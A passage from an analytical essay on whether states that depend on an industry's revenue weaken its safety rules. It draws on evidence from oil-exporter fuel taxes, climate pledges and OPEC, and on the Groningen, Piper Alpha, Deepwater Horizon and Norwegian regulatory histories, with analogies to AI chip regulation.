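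Tsoy's model is the best argument among the published models that dependence and safety rules can go together, but it covers only mistakes that cost customers money. It excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't invent refund policies, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, because the victims are not its customers. When the harm falls on outsiders, the fee gives the supplier no incentive to prevent it, so the government has to apply the pressure itself.

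### Predictions that real cases can test

The models disagree about a good deal, but between them they yield five predictions about governments that have the power to act.

- As an industry's share of national income or tax revenue grows, the government's safety rules for it become weaker. The fairest test follows one government over time. A comparison between countries can mislead, because companies also move to places with lenient rules, which produces the same pattern without any minister changing course. A costly and binding limit adopted at the height of a boom would count against the prediction.

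- Independent regulators soften the effect. If ministers' short terms or their friendships with the industry cause the problem, then officials with secure jobs and their own budget should enforce rules that ministers would have dropped. If the country really does lose more from the rule than it gains, independence should make much less difference, since an impartial official would do the same sum and reach the same answer.

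- Large firms gain more from lax enforcement than from lax statutes. One would expect strict laws on paper, followed by extensions, exemptions and fines that are small for the size of the company. If large firms instead obtained weak laws at the outset and then faced normal enforcement, lobbying would be a better explanation than threats that the government cannot keep.

- Market power makes a government friendlier to limits on supply but not to limits on use. A state whose companies dominate a market might accept a quota on chip sales and still oppose a cap on training runs. It should also be more relaxed about a product that only its own companies make than about one with a foreign substitute.

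- Exposed states oppose restraint abroad. In the example of a foreign cap that lowers both sales and prices, the exporter loses 21% of the sector's income, so it opposes the cap once the sector exceeds about 7% of its GDP, even if it gets the full safety benefit. A small state can do little beyond lobbying. A large one can retaliate, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the digital services of American companies, a precedent that Irwin and colleagues expect AI superpowers to follow.

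## Statistics from oil-exporting countries

Oil offers a much larger sample than chips for testing these predictions. Dozens of countries export it, and their dependence ranges from a few percent of their income to nearly all of it. Researchers can follow many of them through half a century of booms and slumps. Most of the research concerns economic growth or democracy, but a smaller and newer group of studies examines whether oil makes a government less willing to limit the harm oil does.

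### The dispute over the resource curse

The economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner started the modern debate in 1995, when they found that countries with large raw-material exports relative to GDP grew more slowly in the long run (Chirkova, *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies*, 2017). In their 1997 work, they found the same pattern in 95 developing countries between 1970 and 1990 (Stevens, Lahn and Kooroshy, *The Resource Curse Revisited*, 2015). Later results have been mixed. Critics complained of small samples and short periods, and pointed to exceptions such as Botswana, Chile and Malaysia.

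In 2008 Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte criticized measuring dependence by resource exports as a share of GDP. That share can be large because a country exports a lot of oil or because the rest of its economy is small. If a country exports $10 billion of oil from a $100 billion economy, the share is 10%. If war or bad government then shrinks the economy to $20 billion while oil exports stay the same, the share rises to 50%, and the poor growth has caused the dependence. When Brunnschweiler and Bulte looked instead at the value of the resources in the ground, they found that countries with more resource wealth tended to grow faster.

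A country's apparent dependence varies a good deal with the measure used. In Chirkova's figures, raw materials make up 62% of Norway's exports, but resource rent is only 9% of its GDP. The same problem applies to chips, since Korea's chip share would rise if its carmakers declined.

Researchers have also disputed whether oil makes countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than other countries, and suggested that rulers with oil money can tax lightly and pay for larger security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo responded in 2011 with data going back to 1800. They followed each country before and after it found oil, because comparing countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark mixes the effect of oil with their other differences, and they saw no general move toward dictatorship.

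Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that looking at the long run hid a change in who received the money. Foreign companies kept much of the income from oil until the 1970s, when many governments nationalized their oil industries. Andersen and Ross found that oil did make a transition to democracy less likely after the nationalizations.

Oil's political effect may depend heavily on whether the state collects the rent. Stevens and colleagues note that the state owns underground resources in most legal systems, so the first revenues go to the government or to an elite close to it. Chip profits mostly go to shareholders, so estimates from modern oil states probably overstate how far chip income frees a government from depending on its taxpayers. The estimates are much less informative about how hard a rich private company will lobby.

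### What exporters charge for gasoline

Nearly every government taxes or subsidizes gasoline, so fuel prices are a good record of how exporters and importers treat a harmful product. Ross, Chad Hazlett and Paasha Mahdavi collected monthly pump prices for 157 countries from 2003 to 2015 and published their first results in 2017. In a news report on the work, *Petrol taxes drop globally despite climate change* (2017), Ross said, "The problem tends to be oil-exporting countries," and named Nigeria, Algeria, Angola and several Gulf states. He also criticized the United States, which had last raised its federal gasoline tax in 1993.

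The researchers estimated the cost of supplying a liter of gasoline as the New York wholesale price plus an allowance for distribution, then subtracted that cost from the pump price. If drivers pay more than the supply cost, the government is in effect taxing gasoline, and if they pay less, it is subsidizing it. Because the method uses what drivers actually pay, it doesn't count a tax that a government announces but offsets elsewhere.

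Of the 155 countries that could be compared, 133 taxed gasoline for most of the period and 22, all oil exporters, subsidized it. But Mahdavi and Ross (2017), in *The Political Economy of Hydrocarbon Wealth and Fuel Prices*, call dependence on oil exports necessary but not sufficient for subsidies. Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands produce oil or gas but have some of the highest gasoline prices in the world.

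In *Why Do Governments Tax or Subsidize Fossil Fuels?*, Mahdavi, Martinez-Alvarez and Ross (2022) ran a regression across 139 countries. Each additional percentage point of GDP from oil and gas was associated with a net fuel tax 1.6 cents a liter lower, after controlling for income, government debt and general sales taxes. By this estimate, a country that gets 20% of its GDP from oil and gas would charge 32 cents a liter less than one that gets none. That is about as much as the median country's whole tax, which was 29 cents in 2003 and 37 cents in 2015.

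A government can make its country more dependent on oil by neglecting other industries. To account for this, Mahdavi and colleagues used a technique called instrumental variables. They compared countries using only the differences in dependence predicted by oil endowment per person in 1960, which today's fuel taxes cannot have caused. The estimated effect roughly doubled, to about 3 cents a liter for each percentage point of dependence. A second version, based on where oil-bearing rock lies, gave similar results.

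This works only if the 1960 endowment affects gasoline taxes solely through present oil income. But decades of oil might also have shaped a country's civil service or its citizens' idea of a fair price for fuel. The three political scientists call their analysis exploratory and make no strong causal claims.

Within each country, taxes were also lower in years when oil made up more of the economy, as the first prediction in the previous section implies. Some of this correlation may be automatic, because all 22 subsidizers fixed their pump prices by decree. When the world price rises, oil becomes a larger part of an exporter's GDP, and the gap between the world price and the fixed pump price widens without any change in policy. The regression removes price movements that all countries share in a given year, but exporters feel those movements more strongly, so it may not remove the whole effect.

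Dependence on oil was associated with low fuel taxes as much in democracies as in autocracies. Taxes also changed little before elections, differing from their usual level by less than half a cent a liter in each of the four preceding quarters. Discoveries of giant oil fields did not lead to lower taxes either. The tax was about 4 cents higher in the month of a discovery, but this is a weak test because the money from a new field usually arrives five to ten years later.

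Three cases in Mahdavi and Ross suggest that changes in fuel prices and taxes after an oil or gas discovery vary widely by country. Bolivia froze its gasoline price two months after it found its largest gas field in 2004. Brazil's gasoline tax fell by 35%, from 81 to 53 cents a liter, in roughly the two years after a large offshore discovery. In Vietnam, taxes rose after discoveries between 2003 and 2005.

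Cheap gasoline may be weak evidence of how willing a government is to restrain its main industry, because a gasoline subsidy does little for an oil exporter's sales abroad. If Saudi Arabia made its own drivers pay more, they would burn less, and it would have more oil to export at the full world price. The subsidy therefore looks like a way of sharing oil rents with citizens. Mahdavi and colleagues explain low taxes similarly, arguing that governments with oil money need less tax revenue. If the Korean government used a windfall from memory chips to cut income tax or hand out free AI subscriptions, we would likewise learn little about whether it would accept a limit on memory exports.

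### Reforms that did not last

Governments that depend on oil do sometimes raise fuel prices, mostly when they run short of money. The Economic Research Forum, a research network for the Middle East, says recent reforms were concentrated in oil exporters mainly because oil revenue fell. In the 22 persistent subsidizers, the average subsidy fell from 42 cents a liter in January 2014 to 7 cents in June 2016. Some of these governments raised pump prices, while in the other countries the subsidy shrank because the world price collapsed. Almost all 22 kept fixed prices, so Mahdavi and Ross warned that the subsidies would probably return when oil prices recovered.

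Later data mostly support this. Mahdavi, Ross and Simoni (2025), in *Fossil fuel subsidy reforms have become more fragile*, studied 21 oil and gas producers that had accounted for 97% of the world's gasoline subsidies. These governments attempted about 130 reforms between 2016 and 2023, and 70% failed within a year, according to Sustainability Online's *World is 'missing opportunity' to transition away from fossil fuels*. Energyworth Online's *Fuel subsidy reforms misfire in most oil-producing countries* reports that 91% failed within three years and that the most ambitious reforms were the most likely to fail. Governments canceled about a third of the reforms outright, often after mass protests. Inflation, weaker currencies and rising oil prices eroded the others.

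Martinez-Alvarez, Hazlett and colleagues found in *Political leadership has limited impact on fossil fuel taxes and subsidies* (2022) that individual leaders had small and short-lived effects on fuel taxes. Van den Bergh and Savin called the study's empirical basis feeble. The researchers rejected this criticism in *Reply to van den Bergh and Savin* (2023) and repeated that most reforms fade within a year.

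This record fits the prediction that dependent governments more often fail to keep rules than to pass them. An AI rule could weaken just as quietly. A law that forbids training runs above a fixed amount of computing becomes less effective as better methods get more out of the same amount, and a government that dislikes the law can let it weaken by not updating it.

But all 21 countries were already heavy subsidizers, so their failure rate cannot be compared with that of importers. Importers also give in to pressure to subsidize fuel. Nearly half of the world's countries adopted emergency fuel subsidies during the Iran war of 2026, according to Sustainability Online's summary of a *Science* editorial by Mahdavi and Ross. Mahdavi and Ross attribute this to the price signs at gas stations, which drivers see every day. AI safety rules have no such sign, and few voters will notice if a testing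 requirement adds a little to the price of a subscription, so the protests that stopped many fuel reforms are a poor guide to AI regulation.

### Climate pledges and carbon prices

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own pledge to limit greenhouse gas emissions. In *The domestic politics of international climate commitments*, Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum (2020) studied why some pledges are more ambitious than others. They used ratings that express each pledge as the global warming that would result if every country made a comparable effort, judged by the standard of fairness most favourable to that country. The ratings range from 1.2°C for the most ambitious pledges to more than 5.1°C for the least ambitious, which include those of Russia and Saudi Arabia.

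Their main regression covers 149 countries and controls for income, democracy and vulnerability to climate change. Coal rent worth an extra 1% of GDP went with a pledge about 1°C less ambitious. That sounds enormous, but coal rent averages only 0.07% of GDP, so the figure describes a handful of countries. Oil and gas had no significant effect. (When the researchers tried two other ratings of climate policy, one of them gave a weak negative effect for oil.)

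The oil result is evidence against a large negative effect of the kind found for coal. Its estimate and standard error imply that a country with oil rent worth 20% of GDP would have a pledge 0.4°C more ambitious than a country without oil, with a 95% range from about 0.4°C less ambitious to 1.3°C more. However, two features of the method slightly favor oil states. The ratings stop at 5.1°C, so they cannot distinguish a bad pledge from a terrible one. And if oil makes countries less democratic, as Ross argued, then controlling for democracy leaves out the harm oil does to pledges by weakening democracy.

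Coal and oil might also differ because countries burn much of their coal at home, in power stations that a climate pledge covers, while the emissions from burning exported oil are counted in the buyer's accounts. Norway can promise deep cuts at home and go on exporting. A pledge therefore requires an oil exporter to restrain its citizens but not its main source of income, which makes the absence of an oil effect much less reassuring than it looks. The parallel in AI would be a Korean rule on chatbots sold in Seoul, which would hardly affect SK hynix.

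Climate policy is also an imperfect comparison because almost all the harm from one country's emissions falls on other countries. In the previous section's worked example, even a state that earned only 5% of its GDP from the industry refused restraint when other countries bore almost all the harm. A weak climate pledge is therefore poor evidence that economic dependence was the cause. Tørstad and colleagues found that countries more vulnerable to climate change made more ambitious pledges, although the result was only weakly significant. Ministers who expect an AI disaster to hit their own country may be more willing to act than climate policy suggests.

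Research on carbon prices also emphasizes how much fossil fuel a country burns. Levi, Flachsland and Jakob (2020), in *Political Economy Determinants of Carbon Pricing*, compared carbon prices in 262 countries, states and provinces. Because many of these places have no carbon price, they used a Tobit model, a form of regression suited to data with many zeros. Good government and public attitudes best explained carbon prices, and they identified fossil fuel consumption as the main obstacle. Driscoll (2021), in *Drivers of Carbon Price Adoption in Wealthy Democracies*, likewise found that rich democracies were more likely to adopt a carbon price if they used less fossil energy. Norway, which burns little fossil fuel for electricity, has taxed carbon since 1991, including emissions from its offshore oil platforms.

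In *The political economy of carbon pricing*, Dolphin, Pollitt and Newbery (2020) separated the decision whether to adopt a carbon price from the decision how high to set it. An earlier version, covering 1990 to 2012, found that places with more coal power and more industry were less likely to adopt a price and more likely to keep it low. In the final version, these factors mainly affected adoption, and once a price was adopted, its level tended to stay the same. This goes somewhat against the idea that a dependent government passes a strict law and then fails to apply it, since the resistance here came at the adoption stage.

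Dolphin and colleagues conclude that a carbon price passes when the government compensates the industries that lose from it, or after those industries have weakened. Similarly, Droste, Chatterton and Skovgaard (2024), in *A political economy theory of fossil fuel subsidy reforms in OECD countries*, report that rich countries find subsidy reform easier when renewable energy has a larger share of the market. Both findings suggest that restraining AI will be difficult in the near term, because the industry is growing and nothing comparable is ready to replace its income.

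Independent checks on a ruler may make an oil-dependent state more willing to restrain the industry. Kakenmaster (2024), in *The Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes*, studied 108 countries under authoritarian government between 1990 and 2021. Higher oil and gas income led to higher greenhouse gas emissions, but much less so where other institutions could constrain the leader. One would expect this if rulers pursue oil rents for their own benefit rather than the country's. However, emissions are a loose measure of policy, because pumping and refining oil produce emissions whatever the government intends. The study also excludes democracies, such as Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands.

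### OPEC and the price of oil

OPEC's production quotas are a test of whether dependent states can hold back supply when scarcity would raise the price and earn them more as a group. Members have negotiated these quotas since 1982 to raise revenue, and any benefit to the climate is a side effect.

Joint cuts are difficult because each member does better if the others do the cutting. Suppose that exporters with 40% of world output all cut production by 10%. World supply falls by 4%, and their revenue holds up if the price rises by 11%. That will happen if a 1% rise in price reduces demand by less than about 0.36% and nobody else pumps more. If a member with 5% of world output makes the same cut alone, world supply falls by only 0.5%, so its revenue holds up only if a 1% rise in price reduces demand by less than 0.045%. If the reduction in demand is between those two figures, the members gain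 from a joint cut, but each gains by cheating.

In 2014, the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that OPEC members normally exceeded their production quotas. He also found that membership made hardly any difference to how much a country produced, whether he compared members with similar countries outside OPEC or compared countries' production before and after they joined. He concluded that OPEC was closer to a political club that gives its members international standing than to a working cartel.

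Saudi Arabia is a partial exception, because it produces enough to move the price by itself and has at times cut production to do so. Colgan's data also end before the much larger cuts that OPEC and Russia agreed in 2020, when the pandemic had sharply reduced demand. OPEC's weakness also has outside causes. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that its members produce less than 40% of the world's oil and gas. Stevens and colleagues described OPEC in 2015 as defending its market share at the expense of the price.

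Korea has one advantage over OPEC in limiting the supply of memory chips, because Samsung and SK hynix answer to the same government. It could impose a quota on both without a treaty and punish either for breaking it. The threat to the quota would come from the American company Micron and the Chinese manufacturers now entering the market. OPEC's history suggests that a profitable limit on chips is plausible if one government controls most of the supply, but unlikely if several governments have to trust each other.

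Exporters view limits on demand differently. In the UN climate talks, Saudi Arabia has long sought compensation for oil exporters that lose sales because of other countries' climate policies. By the previous section's reasoning, a chip exporter would have the same attitude toward a foreign cap on training runs, which would reduce both sales and prices.

### What petroleum workers oppose

Governments may also avoid restraining an industry because of voters whose jobs depend on it. Mahdavi (2025), in *Green Backlash and Fossil Societies*, lists people in fossil fuel communities as a source of resistance to climate policy, alongside fossil fuel companies and the governments that rely on them. Norway is a useful place to study such people because it has both a large petroleum industry and broad public support for climate action.

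A survey of Norwegians that Endre Tvinnereim and Elisabeth Ivarsflaten published in 2016 found that petroleum workers were more opposed than other people to climate policies that would hurt their own industry, such as producing less oil and gas. They differed much less from everyone else on policies that threatened it less, including support for renewable energy. The workers seem to have been defending their jobs rather than opposing climate policy in general. But their jobs may not have caused their opinions, because people who worry a great deal about the climate may avoid working for oil companies.

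By analogy, chip workers might accept safety tests for AI models but oppose a cap on chip production. Korea has few chip workers, however, and far more people who own shares in Samsung or SK hynix. Shareholders can also leave the industry more easily than an oil worker in Stavanger can, since it takes a moment to sell shares and years to learn another trade. But selling after news of a rule comes out is too late to avoid the loss.

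## Safety rules for oil and gas when the state takes the revenue

Official inquiries are better evidence than cross-country averages of what happens inside a government when one official needs an industry's money and another wants to slow the industry down, because investigators can read internal emails and question ministers under oath. The Netherlands, Britain and the United States all held such inquiries after oil or gas production caused serious harm. In each country, the department that regulated the industry also had a stake in its output. Norway, which relied on petroleum more than any of them, separated these two roles in 2004 without a recent disaster to prompt the change.

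### A gas field that paid for the Dutch welfare state

In 1959 drillers found one of the world's largest gas fields under Groningen, a province in the northern Netherlands. The state let NAM, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, extract the gas, and formed a partnership with the two companies to share the proceeds. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch state earned €360bn from Groningen gas production over 60 years* (2022) puts the field's total revenue at €428 billion, adjusted for inflation, of which €363.7 billion, or 85%, went to the state. In the peak year of 1985, Dutch gas revenue came to 5% of the economy.

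The fullest account of what went wrong is *Groningers before Gas* (2023), by the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen. The committee collected 631,500 digital documents and heard witnesses under oath. It found that maximizing the value of the gas was the only public aim the partners wrote into their agreements. Most of those agreements stayed secret, and the founding contract became public only in 2018, after a Groningen resident found it in the National Archives.

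The minister of economic affairs represented the state in the partnership and was also responsible for the energy supply and the safety of the people who lived above the field. The safety regulator, State Supervision of Mines (SodM, from its Dutch initials), was part of his ministry. SodM had a mandate to close a gas field that became dangerous, but the ministry excluded Groningen from it because the country needed the gas too much. Several heads of SodM testified that they would have shut a smaller field at once after earthquakes as strong as Groningen's. The models of unenforceable threats predict this difference in treatment.

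Nobody expected earthquakes when production began in 1963. After one struck near the town of Assen in 1986, a local geographer, Meent van der Sluis, blamed gas extraction, and a NAM spokesman called the idea a fairy tale. In 1990 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more in the next fifty years at less than 10%. NAM, SodM and two scientific institutes accepted the link in a joint study in 1993. The Dutch meteorological institute, KNMI, later put the strongest possible earthquake at magnitude 3.9. It gave this figure a probability of only 84%, but the ministry, the companies and outside experts all treated it as a ceiling, and so expected nothing worse than cracked walls. Revenue cannot fully explain why the risk was underestimated, because MIT and KNMI also underestimated it and had no share in the gas.

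### From the Huizinge earthquake to higher production

In August 2012 an earthquake of magnitude 3.6 struck near the village of Huizinge. Because it was only about three kilometers deep, under soft clay that amplifies shaking, the ground moved as violently as it had in the southern city of Roermond during a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in 1992. Two SodM employees then redid the statistics using only earthquakes from the Groningen field, whereas earlier studies had pooled several fields. They concluded that stronger earthquakes were possible and that the data did not establish an upper limit on magnitude.

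SodM shared its first findings with the ministry in September. Officials there discussed cutting production immediately, and the only one with geological training argued that uncertainty was no reason to wait. His superiors did not inform the minister, who was about to leave office. In November GasTerra, the partnership's sales company, told the ministry that the country could manage with about 20 billion cubic meters less Groningen gas a year. Households burned gas with an unusually low heat content, but engineers could make a substitute by mixing nitrogen into gas from elsewhere. The officials did not pass this on to the new minister, Henk Kamp, either.

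In January 2013 SodM formally advised the government to cut production as fast and as far as was realistic, because people might die. Kamp ordered more research but did not cut production. Output then rose 13%, from 47.77 billion cubic meters in 2012 to 53.86 billion in 2013, according to figures compiled by SP Groningen, the provincial branch of the Socialist Party. In the Loppersum area, where Huizinge lies, it rose 11%.

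No minister had ordered the increase. GasTerra was trying to sell as much as a multiyear production limit allowed, and its bonuses rewarded getting close to that limit. A cold spring raised demand. In May the company realized that its expected sales might cause offense and told the ministry that it could still limit them. An official replied that the demand "only shows that NL needs Groningen very much", and sales went ahead. GasTerra's supervisory board, which included a government representative, later gave the year's sales performance ten out of ten.

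The decision for 2014 shows the budget's influence more directly. Kamp proposed a limit of 40 billion cubic meters. The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, objected that the planned reduction was already "an enormous loss for the budget", and the cabinet settled on 42.5 billion. The Netherlands earned €15.3 billion from all its gas fields in 2013, so the extra 2.5 billion cubic meters were worth at most about €700 million at that year's prices, or roughly 0.1% of GDP. When mild weather then cut demand, Kamp pressed GasTerra to find enough buyers to reach the limit.

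Dijsselbloem testified that SodM's reasoning had not impressed him, and both ministers could cite the danger of leaving homes without heat. The Committee of Inquiry called that danger a smokescreen. Each time the government later made a cut that SodM had recommended, the gas supply remained sufficient. The oil companies lobbied against a €500 million nitrogen plant that would have made further cuts easier, because they feared that gas would stay in the ground. The government then postponed the plant in 2016.

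Most of the harm fell on Groningen, a thinly populated province, while the whole country shared the revenue. By the end of 2022, residents had filed more than 267,000 claims for damage, and witnesses told the committee that the government would have acted sooner if the earthquakes had struck the crowded west of the country. Such a cabinet resembles the hypothetical government described earlier, which gives little weight to the people a disaster would hurt. People who live near a noisy data center might fare much as Groningen's residents did.

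### The Safety Board's report and the closure of the field

The Dutch Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, published its report on Groningen in February 2015. The board described the companies and the ministry as a "closed system", according to Fox Business' *Report says Dutch authorities, energy companies put gas revenues ahead*. It also criticised the regulator, SodM, for lacking independence, according to DutchNews.nl's *Public safety downplayed for profits in Groningen gas fields* (2015). The board wanted the government to rebuild the partnership, bring in other ministries and strengthen SodM.

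Kamp replied in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Gaswinning Groningen-veld* (2015) that he kept the state's financial interest separate from his duty to ensure safety, but he admitted that holding both roles made the system less transparent. He also pointed out that under the law, a minister could reject a company's production plan only to ensure orderly extraction or to prevent unacceptable damage from ground movement, so human safety counted only as a consequence of damage to buildings. He promised to write safety into the law directly, and parliament did so in 2017.

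In the ministry's *Mijnbouw* (2015), Kamp proposed to give the regulator, SodM, its own enforcement powers and to bar ministers from dictating how it investigated or what it concluded. But he reserved the emergency powers for grave dangers for himself, and he kept SodM in his ministry rather than moving it to another or making it an independent agency. He argued that this preserved democratic accountability, because parliament can question and dismiss a minister who answers for everything but has less control over an autonomous regulator. The argument is respectable, but parliament had been unable to use that control in 2013, when officials had kept the key facts even from the minister.

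Much of the remaining pressure to limit production came from courts and residents. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, annulled Kamp's production decision in November 2015 and set a lower limit. It overturned another of his decisions in 2017 because he had not properly weighed people's safety. That same year, a court ordered prosecutors to investigate whether NAM was criminally liable. Shell and ExxonMobil then wanted the state to take over responsibility for production levels. After another strong earthquake in January 2018, the new minister, Eric Wiebes, decided to end production altogether.

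By then the Netherlands depended much less on the gas. Revenue had fallen from €15.3 billion in 2013 to €3.2 billion in 2017, and the committee concluded that closure damaged the budget far less than it would have a few years earlier. The timing fits the prediction that governments restrain an industry more readily as its share of their income falls. However, the production cuts themselves caused part of the fall in revenue. Groningen's output dropped by 56% over the same years while gas revenue dropped by 79%, so lower prices must also have contributed a good deal.

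Later events fit the prediction less well. Gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, making the remaining gas much more valuable, but the government kept to its plan. Normal production ended in October 2023, according to Reuters' *Dutch Senate Approves Law to Permanently Close Shell, Exxon-Operated Groningen Gas Field*. The field ran for two more days during a cold spell in January 2024, and the Senate approved permanent closure that April. DutchNews.nl's *Senate votes to end gas drilling in Groningen this year* (2024) reports that all three parties then negotiating to form a right-wing government voted for the law, although they had backed a delay two weeks before. Natural Gas World's *Goodbye Groningen* (2024) estimates that about 450 billion cubic meters remain underground. At an assumed 30 cents a cubic meter, that gas would sell for €135 billion, about an eighth of the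 Netherlands' annual GDP.

A state can therefore give up a very large sum for safety. The closure came eleven years after SodM's advice, and the earthquakes have not stopped. One of magnitude 2.8 shook the north of the province in August 2026 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Earthquake of 2.8 shakes northern Groningen*). The closure may also face new pressure, since the trade magazine Petroleum Economist ran a feature in June 2026 headlined "Groningen: Europe's saving grace?"

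SodM was still part of the economic affairs ministry in May 2026, when it sent a letter bearing the ministry's name. The Committee of Inquiry had recommended that a board of several people run SodM, so that it would not have a single head who depends on the ministry's top official for a performance review. The committee also wanted SodM to be able to take its case to the full cabinet when an industry is too important to shut down. A law to create the board was in progress in 2026. But SodM complained in *Kabinet zegt inspecties onafhankelijker te maken* (2025) that another bill, meant to make all state inspectorates more independent, would give ministers more control over what it inspects.

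### Piper Alpha and the British energy department

On July 6, 1988, gas escaped and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform that Occidental Petroleum ran in the North Sea, and 167 people died. A night crew had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The fire grew much worse when pipelines from neighboring platforms burst.

Britain's tax authority collected most of the oil revenue. The Department of Energy collected royalties, and it also licensed oil fields, pressed for high production and inspected platforms for safety. Oil revenue reached about £12 billion in the 1984–85 tax year, about 3% of GDP. After oil prices collapsed, it fell to about £3 billion in the year of the Piper Alpha disaster.

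The government had considered the conflict in 1980, when a committee under the engineer J. H. Burgoyne reviewed offshore safety. The majority advised leaving responsibility for it with the Department of Energy. Two trade unionists dissented and wanted to transfer it to the Health and Safety Executive, which already inspected factories on land. The government followed the majority. Occidental had received an internal warning that a long gas fire could destroy the platform.

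Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He found that the department had too few inspectors and that its visit to Piper Alpha shortly before the explosion had been too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations and in 1991 moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive. New regulations required operators to write a "safety case" for each installation, identifying the major hazards and showing that they were under control.

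Cullen based the transfer mainly on competence, although reformers often cite him as the authority for keeping revenue and safety apart. The Health and Safety Executive already used a more modern style of regulation on land, and he doubted that the energy department could adopt it. The department's small staff, outdated rules and years of encouraging production also explain those superficial inspections better than a treasury desperate for money does, since oil mattered far less to the British budget at the time of the disaster than it had four years earlier.

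The later safety record also can't show how much the transfer achieved, because Britain changed both the regulator and the rules within a couple of years, while the whole industry was reacting to 167 deaths. The old department might have done reasonably well with safety cases and more inspectors.

### The Minerals Management Service

The state's roles as revenue collector and safety regulator were most fully combined in American offshore drilling. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the Interior Department, leased tracts of the seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties and regulated the drilling. Interior Secretary James Watt set it up in 1982, after a commission found that the government was failing to collect much of what companies owed. The MMS collected more than $20 billion in 2008, a record.

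The agency had clear warnings about its equipment rules. A blowout preventer is a stack of valves on top of a well, with blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency. A study the MMS commissioned in 2004 found that only three of fourteen new rigs had preventers able to cut the pipe under the water pressure at their maximum depth. In 2009 the agency proposed to make safety management plans compulsory, an idea it had first considered in the early 1990s. Companies objected, and the rule was still pending when BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig on April 20, 2010. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

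President Obama halted deepwater drilling for about five months. Within a month of the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the end of the MMS, and he divided its work among three new offices. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue collects the money, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management leases the seabed, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspects rigs. The safety plans became mandatory that autumn.

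*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the national commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill, blamed a built-in conflict between earning revenue and enforcing safety. The Interior Department's inspector general had also reported in 2008 that nearly a third of the staff in an office that sold the government's share of oil and gas had accepted gifts from companies, and that some had taken drugs and had sex with industry employees.

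But those employees worked in Colorado and had no part in approving wells in the Gulf. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the political scientist Christopher Carrigan found that the agency's royalty collectors and offshore regulators had operated as largely separate organizations long before the breakup, and concluded that housing both in one agency had not caused the spill. In his account, the offshore staff favored production because presidents and members of Congress of both parties had wanted more domestic oil for years. Moving the royalty office to another agency would not have changed this political pressure.

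The MMS also lacked money for inspectors. It had about 55 for roughly 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. The $20 billion it brought in could have paid for more, but Congress set the agency's budget and the royalties went elsewhere. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the new safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

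### Norway before and after 2004

The Norwegian state takes a larger share of oil income than most democracies do. Companies pay a 78% tax on petroleum profits, and the state also owns shares in many fields and most of Equinor, the largest producer. The tax authorities and Petoro, a state-owned company, collect this money. From 1972 the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate managed the country's oil and gas resources and also supervised safety, so Norway too had one agency both promoting and policing production, although that agency did not collect the taxes.

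Norway had a disaster of its own while the Petroleum Directorate managed both safety and oil resources. In March 1980 the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating hotel for oil workers, capsized after a brace cracked, killing 123 people. Investigators found old paint inside the crack, which showed that it dated from the rig's construction, but nobody had noticed it. A blowout on the Bravo platform three years earlier had already shown that offshore accidents were a real danger. The government tightened its rules, required companies to show that they met them, and gave the Directorate a stronger role in coordinating safety. It kept safety and resource management in the same agency for another 24 years, although by then the safety staff answered to the ministry responsible for labor rather than the one responsible for oil.

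The 2004 split came out of a general reform. A government white paper on supervision had argued that each inspectorate should have one clear purpose, and parliament agreed. The Directorate kept resource management, and its safety division became the Petroleum Safety Authority. At the time, the Norwegian state's petroleum revenue was more than a tenth of GDP each year, a far larger share than the Dutch state received from Groningen at its height.

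High taxes on oil profits shift much of the cost of safety rules from companies to the state. In Norway, companies can deduct safety equipment from profits taxed at 78 percent, so a $100 million upgrade costs an oil company about $22 million after tax and the state about $78 million. This gives the company less reason to object than it would have in a country with low taxes, but gives the treasury more. Norway has still adopted expensive rules. From the early 1970s it restricted the burning of unwanted gas, so companies had to find a use for the gas before they could produce oil. It also lets workers' safety representatives stop dangerous work.

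Norwegian enforcement has been less strict than that record suggests. The Office of the Auditor General reported in 2019 that the Petroleum Safety Authority relied heavily on trust and made little use of its stronger sanctions. It had sometimes failed to check that companies corrected the faults it found. The authority was fully separate by then, so a regulator can evidently be friendly with an industry without having a share in the revenue.

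Norway also differs from the Netherlands in putting its petroleum income into an investment fund. Under a rule from 2001, the government should spend only the fund's expected yearly return, now set at 3%. If the safety authority closed a field and cost the state 10 billion kroner, the fund would shrink by that amount, but the guideline for annual spending would fall by only 300 million. Dijsselbloem had to cover all the lost gas revenue in the next Dutch budget. The fund and its spending rule may have protected Norwegian regulators more than the reorganization did. A Korean government that saved its windfall from memory chips could likewise restrain the industry with less immediate effect on its budget.

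### Does separation make an industry safer?

The table sets the size of each state's oil and gas revenue beside the way it organized safety. The shares of GDP are approximate.

| Country | Public revenue from oil and gas | Who policed safety at first | What the government changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 5% of GDP in 1985; about 2% in 2013 | Regulator inside the ministry that shared in the gas business | More legal independence, same ministry |
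| United Kingdom | 3% of GDP in 1984–85; under 1% in 1988–89 | Energy department | Moved to the Health and Safety Executive in 1991 |
| United States | About 0.2% of GDP in 2008 | The agency that collected royalties | Separate safety bureau from 2011 |
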